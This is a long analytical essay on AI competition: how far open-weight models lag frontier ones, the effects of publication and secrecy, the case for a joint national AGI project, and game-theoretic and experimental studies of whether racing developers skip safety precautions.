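The usual measure of how quickly open-weight models catch up is the lag between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind. Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months. This is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed how it calculated the average.

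Both estimates favor open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores could be noise. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the 2026 lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Frontier developers also don't always release their best models, so the index leaves some out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the lag was six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that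 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Benchmarks are also a poor guide to usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. They consider open models from 2026 more useful, because these can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

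The lag is weak evidence of how much publication contributes, because followers also catch up in other ways. Many of them have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. 80,000 Hours' growth rates imply that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be 11 months behind (ln 10 / ln 12). If followers are really only four to six months behind, they must be making up a factor of three to four in effective compute somewhere.

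Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, considers three ways that trailing AI developers might keep up with the leaders. They could invent better methods, which Ho doubts because the leaders can pay for the best researchers and run more experiments. They could copy the leaders' methods. Or they could train their own models on answers from the leaders' models, which Ho finds the most convincing explanation and thinks might make their compute several times as effective. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models.

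If Ho is right, followers make much of their progress because leaders sell access to their models, and they would keep much of that advantage even if leaders stopped publishing papers.

### From one paper to several rivals

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, a neural network that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Earlier language networks mostly read one word after another, which made poor use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Other developers soon adopted the design:

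| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's researchers publish the transformer |
| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes GPT, a transformer that it first trained to predict text |
| October 2018 | Google publishes BERT, a transformer for analysing text |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February–March 2023 | Meta releases Llama to researchers, Anthropic releases Claude, and Google opens its chatbot Bard to the public |

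OpenAI took only a year to build on Google's transformer, and it later released a popular product, ChatGPT, before Google did. OpenAI also advanced the field by showing in its GPT-3 paper how much a transformer could gain from scale, and Google could learn from that paper.

Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have taken without the 2017 paper. Researchers had been using attention, the transformer's main component, in other networks since 2014, so another group might well have found a similar design. The transformer's eight inventors also all eventually left Google, and one joined OpenAI, so they could have taken the idea with them.

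Google had given away the basis of ChatGPT, a rival's most successful product. ChatGPT's success led Google and its competitors to spend far more on AI than before, even though such a loss should discourage research. Bostrom's discussion of incentives concentrates on the profits a company loses when others copy it, but in this case copying also created a competitor, and the competition attracted money. The transformer paper may have sped up AI development more by prompting this spending than by saving other researchers from having to invent the design.

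### Has secrecy slowed progress?

Frontier developers now publish much less about their best models. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it that November. Its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and described the training data, but OpenAI did not release the weights. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute, and details of its data and methods, citing both competition and safety.

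Google began restricting publication at about the same time. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then Google's most senior AI researcher, had told colleagues that they would publish papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

Meta's policy on releasing weights has been less consistent. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In April 2026, Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights, though Epoch AI notes that Meta planned to offer open versions eventually.

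Progress has not visibly slowed, and by METR's measure it has been faster since 2024 than before. But spending rose steeply over the same years, so the extra money could have offset a slowdown caused by secrecy.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of each developer's algorithmic progress comes from its rivals' ideas, and secrecy delays those ideas by six months. Each developer is then three months behind in algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each developer's algorithms are about a quarter worse than they would otherwise be, and growth in effective compute makes up the difference in about six weeks. The delay would be longer if developers also spent time rediscovering each other's results. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, permanently wasting a third of the field's research effort causes a delay of about two months.

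Together these come to a little over three months, mostly as a one-off delay. The assumptions are guesses, but a delay of this size would be very hard to see in METR's data.

Secrets also leak when researchers change employers or gossip, and a rival who knows that something is possible has good reason to try it. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with limited public information.

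### DeepSeek's published methods

OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked when it previewed the model in September 2024, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months later. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's speculative guess for o1. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its method and weights.

DeepSeek trained R1 using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning it had described in February 2024. Developers had often trained a second large model to estimate how well the first should do on each question. GRPO saves compute by using an average instead of the second model. The model answers a question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then get 0.75 and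 the wrong ones −0.25 (before a scaling step), and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

Alibaba was using GRPO in its mathematical models by September 2024, seven months after DeepSeek described it. In May 2024 DeepSeek published another method, multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text that a transformer has already processed. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 in July 2025.

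R1's answers also made useful training data. DeepSeek used them to train some of Alibaba's open-weight models. One with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 83.9%. Other Chinese developers followed DeepSeek in releasing weights. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

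This is good evidence that published methods spread quickly among followers. Their effect on the frontier is harder to judge, because leading developers can also read DeepSeek's papers but rarely disclose which methods they use. If a published method doubled the efficiency of everyone's training, the frontier would move forward by a little over three months, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a tenth. Some methods favour the leaders. Ho points out that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with training compute, and that the most important ideas, including reasoning models, have mostly come from companies with a lot of compute. Secrecy at those companies therefore probably slows the field more than DeepSeek's openness speeds it up.

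### Shared tools and shared models

Competitors are more willing to share tools. Most AI researchers build their models with free software such as PyTorch, which Meta developed, instead of writing their own. In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation whose governing board was to include AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). These companies compete in chips, cloud services or AI models, but each gains when more people can use its products easily. This illustrates Bostrom's point that a company can give away software and profit from the products that go with it.

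The move to a foundation matters because a company can let everyone use its software and still control how it develops. Nagle (2024), who examines the PyTorch case with Daniel Yue, distinguishes the right to use a technology from the right to govern it. Other companies may hesitate to improve software that one company controls, since the owner could later steer it in a direction that hurts them.

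Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, say that frameworks like PyTorch helped speed up AI development. This is very plausible, but nobody can observe how the field would have developed without these frameworks. Even a count of outside contributions would measure how much companies worked on a framework, not how quickly AI improved.

Open-weight models attract much less joint work than ordinary software projects. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with a similar number of AI models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By their measures, people interacted over 100 times as much on the software projects. Of the people who contributed directly to the models, 98.91% were members of the organisation that published the model or Hugging Face staff. Outsiders mostly asked for help using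 a model or reported how well it performed.

Ye and Zhou also interviewed people about the reasons, which included technical barriers, a lack of resources and corporate strategy. A programmer who fixes a bug can send the owner a few lines of code. But someone who improves a model by training it further has new weights, which the original developer can't easily merge with its own, so there is little to send back.

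The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a Hugging Face page often holds only the finished model, while most of the work happened elsewhere. People can also learn from a model without contributing to it, and Ye and Zhou found that knowledge still flowed fairly openly. But releasing weights clearly hasn't led outsiders to develop frontier models together, as they do with software.

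### Shorter leads

Bostrom expected openness to make the last stage of the race to advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the frontier. In his example, a developer that needs six extra months to make a finished system controllable may have to choose between doing that work and keeping its lead if a rival is close behind. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

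A four-month lead over the best open-weight model is too short to allow Bostrom's six-month delay, and a lead of six or seven months would barely be enough. The leading companies are even closer to each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 within a month of each other in early 2026, and Epoch AI scores all three between 155 and 157. None of the three released its model's weights. They had similar resources and hired from the same pool of researchers, which seems to be enough to keep a race close without much publishing.

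Openness mainly adds developers who are a few months behind the leaders. This could still matter. Bostrom argues that a larger group is more likely to include someone who will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that its members will find it harder to agree to slow down. However, compute limits how many developers can join. Paris and colleagues note that few people have the resources to train a model, so having the code and knowledge doesn't mean they can reproduce it.

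It is also hard to predict how long a lead will last. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The release doesn't quite contradict Amodei's estimate, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and still lag in cyber attacks. But a developer planning to use its lead for safety work would have had good reason to revise its plans.

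Bostrom adds that safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so greater openness in AI would speed up other research more than theirs. He is more supportive of openness about safety methods, and of letting outsiders contribute to a developer's safety work and scrutinise its plans.

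## Would one joint project reach AGI faster than competing developers?

Developers that publish their findings still keep their own chips, staff and plans. A joint project would combine those too. A government could create one by merging existing developers, or by starting its own project and taking over most of the available compute.

### What pooling would gain

Most of the gain would come from compute. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that putting American AI compute under one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest existing project. They think this alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would take about as long to grow 4.5-fold (ln 4.5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.1 years).

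The gain in capability could be smaller. If the project had larger training runs but no better algorithms, 80,000 Hours' growth rates imply that milestones would arrive about seven months sooner (ln 4.5 / ln 12). Merging developers creates no new chips for experiments, so better algorithms would have to come from less duplicated work and from sharing findings that the developers now hide from each other. In the rough calculation for secrecy, the delay was a little over three months, so removing it would bring the total gain to about ten months.

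Avoiding duplicate training runs would save little. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If five equal developers with the same 10% share merged and did one run of the old size instead of five, they would free 8% of their combined budget, which is about what three weeks of growth in compute would add. The merged project would gain much more by spending all five budgets on one larger run.

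### What merging could cost

Competition attracts money, as it did after ChatGPT's release. A joint project with no rivals would have less reason to sell its best models, and revenue from such sales currently helps pay for the next ones. A joint project would probably also be more bureaucratic.

The merged project might also choose the wrong method. Five groups that work independently are more likely to include one with the right approach than a single group following one plan. Managers can reduce this risk by funding several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, produced bomb fuel in several ways and developed two bomb designs, but its managers had to pay for methods that might turn out to be unnecessary.

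Whether pooling is worthwhile depends partly on how far away AGI is. Suppose it gives the project a one-year head start, but the project then moves at only a fraction p of the competing developers' pace. A milestone that they would reach in N years takes the project (N − 1)/p years, so the two finish together when

p = 1 − 1/N

With a one-year head start, the project can be up to a third slower and still finish first if AGI is three years away, but only up to a tenth slower if AGI is ten years away. Moving staff and renegotiating contracts would also take time, and a six-month delay would use up half the head start.

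A joint project therefore looks best when AGI is close, researchers know what to build, and compute is the main obstacle, while competition looks better when AGI is far off or nobody knows which method will work.

### How large a national training run could be

Berg and Ho consider a US government project that takes over private AI compute and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They estimate that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, by the end of 2027. That is roughly two years ahead of the trend.

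They estimate the available compute in two ways. One starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8% of GDP, which is their figure for Apollo's peak. They assume that:

- 80% of the money buys hardware
- each dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and 30% more each year
- the run lasts 100 days and uses 40% of the chips' theoretical speed
- a less precise number format doubles that speed.

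Multiplying these together gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The other method extrapolates Nvidia's chip sales to American buyers and gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Together, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

These chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply it, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and emergency powers would give the project priority.

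The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and it leaves out the effect of such large orders on chip prices. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt the project, could cut off its supply of chips. Developers also usually test their methods at intermediate sizes, and more money may not make those tests much quicker.

Private spending has since overtaken the budget. The four largest companies plan capital expenditure for 2026 equal to about 2.4% of the GDP figure that Berg and Ho used. Some of that will go on ordinary cloud services or data centres abroad, but a government would now add more by combining what companies have already bought than by providing more money.

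A fixed annual budget would also slow the project down after a fast start. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, the project's stock of computing power would grow 2.3-fold in its second year, 1.7-fold in its third and less than 1.6-fold in its fourth, even if no chips wore out. OpenAI's compute has recently grown at least threefold a year. A government would have to keep raising the budget steeply or finish the project within a few years.

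### Earlier large projects

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) examines when a government could reach AGI much sooner by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The durations and costs below come from that paper, and dollar amounts are in 2020 dollars.

| Project | Duration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3.5 years | 0.4% of US GDP at its peak | Atomic bombs in 1945 |
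| Apollo | 8 years | 0.4% of US GDP at its peak | Moon landing in 1969 |
| Human Genome Project | 13 years | $400 million a year | Human DNA sequence in 2003 |
| Large Hadron Collider, CERN | About 10 years to build | $475 million a year | Found the Higgs boson in 2012 |
| ITER, a fusion reactor | 12 years planned | Just under $2 billion a year planned | Unfinished |

(Berg and Ho's figure for Apollo is twice as high because they count NASA's whole budget.)

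All five projects had a clear specification. The Manhattan Project's physicists had to build a working atomic bomb, and by 1942 they had divided the problem into parts such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. The genome researchers had about three billion DNA letters to read. CERN's engineers knew what energy their collider had to reach, and ITER's goal is for the fusion reaction to produce ten times as much power as the heating system puts in.

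A specification lets the managers of a joint project divide the work and see how much is left. AGI has no agreed definition, and nobody has a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. They cite DARPA's Strategic Computing programme as a case where a government wrongly thought it was ready for a large AI project.

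In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AGI was probably not yet within reach of such a project, partly because no AI laboratory had raised even several billion dollars a year. This suggested that investors had seen no convincing plan. Anthropic now spends about $10 billion a quarter on compute alone. Extra compute also improves models fairly predictably, which is another sign Levin and Maas proposed looking for. By their criteria, the case for a large project is now much stronger, although investors may be paying for useful products rather than a route to AGI.

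CERN and ITER are weaker precedents for speed. Their members pooled money because each project needed a single, very expensive machine, whereas several companies can each afford their own frontier training runs. ITER also shows how slow a shared project can be. Its seven members include China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research from 2025 to 2034.

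### The race to read the human genome

The Human Genome Project is the most useful comparison because it had a competitor. The project, run by a public consortium, started in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced it would sequence the genome in about three years. The consortium was mapping large pieces of DNA before sequencing each one, whereas Celera broke the whole genome into fragments and used computers to reassemble them.

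The consortium brought its deadlines forward within months. Both groups announced drafts in June 2000, and the consortium completed its sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

Celera probably deserves some credit for those two years, but sequencing machines were also improving rapidly, and both groups bought the new ones. Celera also used data that the consortium had published. The episode is therefore good evidence for having both a competitor and a public project that shares its results, but it gives little support to merging everyone into one project.

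### Proposals and programmes

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. According to MeriTalk, it defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition describes an ambition without specifying what to build, and the commission proposed no particular plan for spending the program's money.

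Others expected the government to act without being asked. In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that American officials would start to consider an AGI Manhattan Project in about 2026 or 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was already calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). But the developers remain separate, and in November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out (Zvi, *AI #195*).

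The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is different. The Department of Energy is to build a shared platform of computers, data and AI models for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, stresses that it is AI "for something" in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

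The mission doesn't merge developers either. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all partners, and researchers on the platform can choose between models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the department had allocated about $250 million to research teams by July 2026. In October it awarded another $159 million to 12 projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Together these awards equal about 0.06% of the four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026. Some of the money may have come from other research, though Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting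 it.

In October 2026 Trump also named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority, so it presumably couldn't order companies to merge.

A "CERN for AI" can mean a single international laboratory, as Gary Marcus proposed in 2017, or just shared computers. The European Commission has moved towards shared computers. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared to CERN. Many companies and scientists could use the centres, so the plan adds compute without pooling research.

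Joint government projects to build AGI are still only proposals. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores how one might work and includes a draft treaty. One model is Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Under that model, AGI would be shared commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science experiment. Forethought calls most of the series work in progress and has no current plans to continue it.

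### Should Western developers merge?

In Forethought's detailed analysis *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Merging would also remove some benefits of competition, such as the reason it gives companies to scrutinise each other's systems.

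A joint American project could either ease or intensify the race between the United States and China. If pooling compute sped up American development, the United States would have a larger lead and could slow down later without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. And if the American government had justified the project as a way to beat China, using the lead to pause might be politically difficult.

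Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. The merged project would have more resources than any single developer has now, and no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Because it would work closely with the government, the two would be less able to check each other. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control.

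The government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by restricting the project's lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because a government can repeal them, while a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They have not modelled how the risks trade off, and they say good access to AI and strong safeguards against a coup could change their minds.

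They also doubt that rising costs will force a merger. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs.

A partial merger could keep some of the competition. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with private companies, which train them further and sell them. This would pool compute for the largest training runs while letting several companies try different ways of improving the shared models. Alternatively, developers could stay separate, but the leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At 80,000 Hours' growth rates, such a model would be about 11 months behind the leader's best.

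## Why might haste lead developers to skip safeguards?

A merger of Western developers might reduce racing, as Hadshar and Davidson expect, but this would make AGI safer only if racing makes developers less careful. Most research on that question uses game theory. Researchers specify each developer's goals and options, then work out what each would choose given the others' choices. The results depend heavily on the assumptions and conflict on some basic points, such as whether a third competitor makes a race more dangerous.

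### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that several later ones respond to. It works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI.
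4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while team B has a capability of 0.4 and chooses 0.5. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of −0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so B wins even though it is less capable. The chance of disaster is then 0.5, whereas it would have been 0.1 if A had won.

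To work out what the teams would do, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

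Suppose both teams know that A is ahead by 0.2. If A chooses a safety level of s, B can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.2, which gives B an expected payoff of just under s − 0.2. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). B therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than 0.2/e, and A chooses the highest level that keeps B behind. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

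When e is 1, A's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. When e is 0.5, the chance is 60%. A, the stronger team, wins in both cases, but the threat from B makes it drop most of its precautions.

In this model, funding can affect safety by changing the gap between teams. With e at 1, a grant that raises A's capability by 0.1 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 70%, while the same grant to B raises it to 90%. If both teams get the grant, the chance stays at 80%. The model has no dates, so it can't show whether a race brings AGI sooner.

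### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety can:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
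| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. When skill matters more (a higher μ), the risk falls or stays the same, because a team gains less by cutting corners.

Information can raise the danger because it lets teams work out when cutting corners would benefit them. Suppose two teams with e at 1 know nothing about their capabilities. If one lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 10% risk of disaster with no benefit. At best, the gain offsets the added risk, so both teams choose total safety.

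A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by skipping precautions, because they matter only if it wins, and it probably won't. When all capabilities are public, a team that sees its lead is small has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A team with a large lead can take more care, but in most cases that added safety doesn't make up for the extra danger in close races.

Making capabilities public or adding teams can lower the risk in some cases. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to a little over 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak.

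The result about information also assumes that the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck, so a lead only makes a team more likely to win. Public information is then usually safer than private information, unless a small lead still nearly guarantees a win. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and teams that are close gain less by skipping safeguards. This version seems more realistic because luck also matters in AI research.

 

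Emery and colleagues also assume that the losers' systems can cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous. Losers tend to be weaker teams that took fewer precautions, and each team can rely on the others' caution instead of taking precautions itself.

### More competitors and more money

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors can be worse than many. In his model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The developer with the loosest restrictions determines the risk, so anyone stricter gives up power without making the world safer. All developers therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, and how loose depends on the developer that most wants to win.

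A developer gains more from slightly loosening its restrictions when this is more likely to change the winner. With N equal developers, that likelihood is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. But Polborn's formula implies that two developers are more reckless than three only if the developer keenest to win would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, adding a third developer increases recklessness.

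In a later model, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a less reassuring conclusion about the effect of having more firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why firms keep racing once enough of them are competing, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

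In a model where speed and safety compete for the same budget, the number of firms also determines whether extra funding makes disaster more or less likely. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also reduce the risk of disaster when there are few firms, because each can fund more safety work alongside its other research, but they increase it when there are many. Determining which case applies to today's frontier developers would require knowing how much they value winning and how likely they think a disaster is, both of which are hard to measure.

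### When safer technology leads to more risk

Making a technology safer can also tempt competitors to use a more dangerous version of it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a new technology. Each can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

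In one example, enmity is fairly low and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, two states with equal knowledge use only the weaker version. If it is below about 17%, they use the powerful one. So if safety research cuts the powerful version's risk from 25% to 15%, the states switch to it, and the risk they run with each deployment rises from 5% to 15%.

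Once both states are using the powerful version of the technology, further safety improvements reduce the risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using it already, so safety research is more likely to help them. Safety research can backfire when competitors are holding back because the technology is dangerous, and an improvement persuades them to use it without removing most of the danger.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a state that has fallen behind can be especially dangerous. If enmity is high and it still has a decent chance of winning, it may gamble on technology it doesn't understand. Helping it catch up could reduce the risk, because it could then get the same performance more safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a smaller gap makes the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues don't recommend helping laggards as a general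 policy. Reducing enmity may work better, since it never raises the risk in their model.

### What people do in an experimental race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 340 people recruited online completed a two-player race, playing as companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 1 point for choosing Safe or 2.4 for choosing Unsafe. If the rival chose Unsafe, those scores fell to 0.6 and 2.

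The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

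These rules make Unsafe very tempting. In a nine-round race, a player's average points would be:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Choose Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also measured people's appetite for risk with a choice of gambles, and it didn't predict how often people chose Unsafe. People did choose Unsafe more often in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, where two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

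The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused the player's, because both players were also responding to earlier events in the race.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. In the fullest analysis, players further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

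Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people less careful. The unsafe choice also earned more points in every round, which would have tempted people even without a race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the models are mostly about disasters that hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han review older contest experiments that bear more directly on competition. People in those experiments often took more risks when this could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize, though results varied with the contest's details.

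### Why a company might be careful anyway

Most of these models assume that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products. Customers pay more for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators can make it pay for harm. Many employees also care about how their work affects other people.

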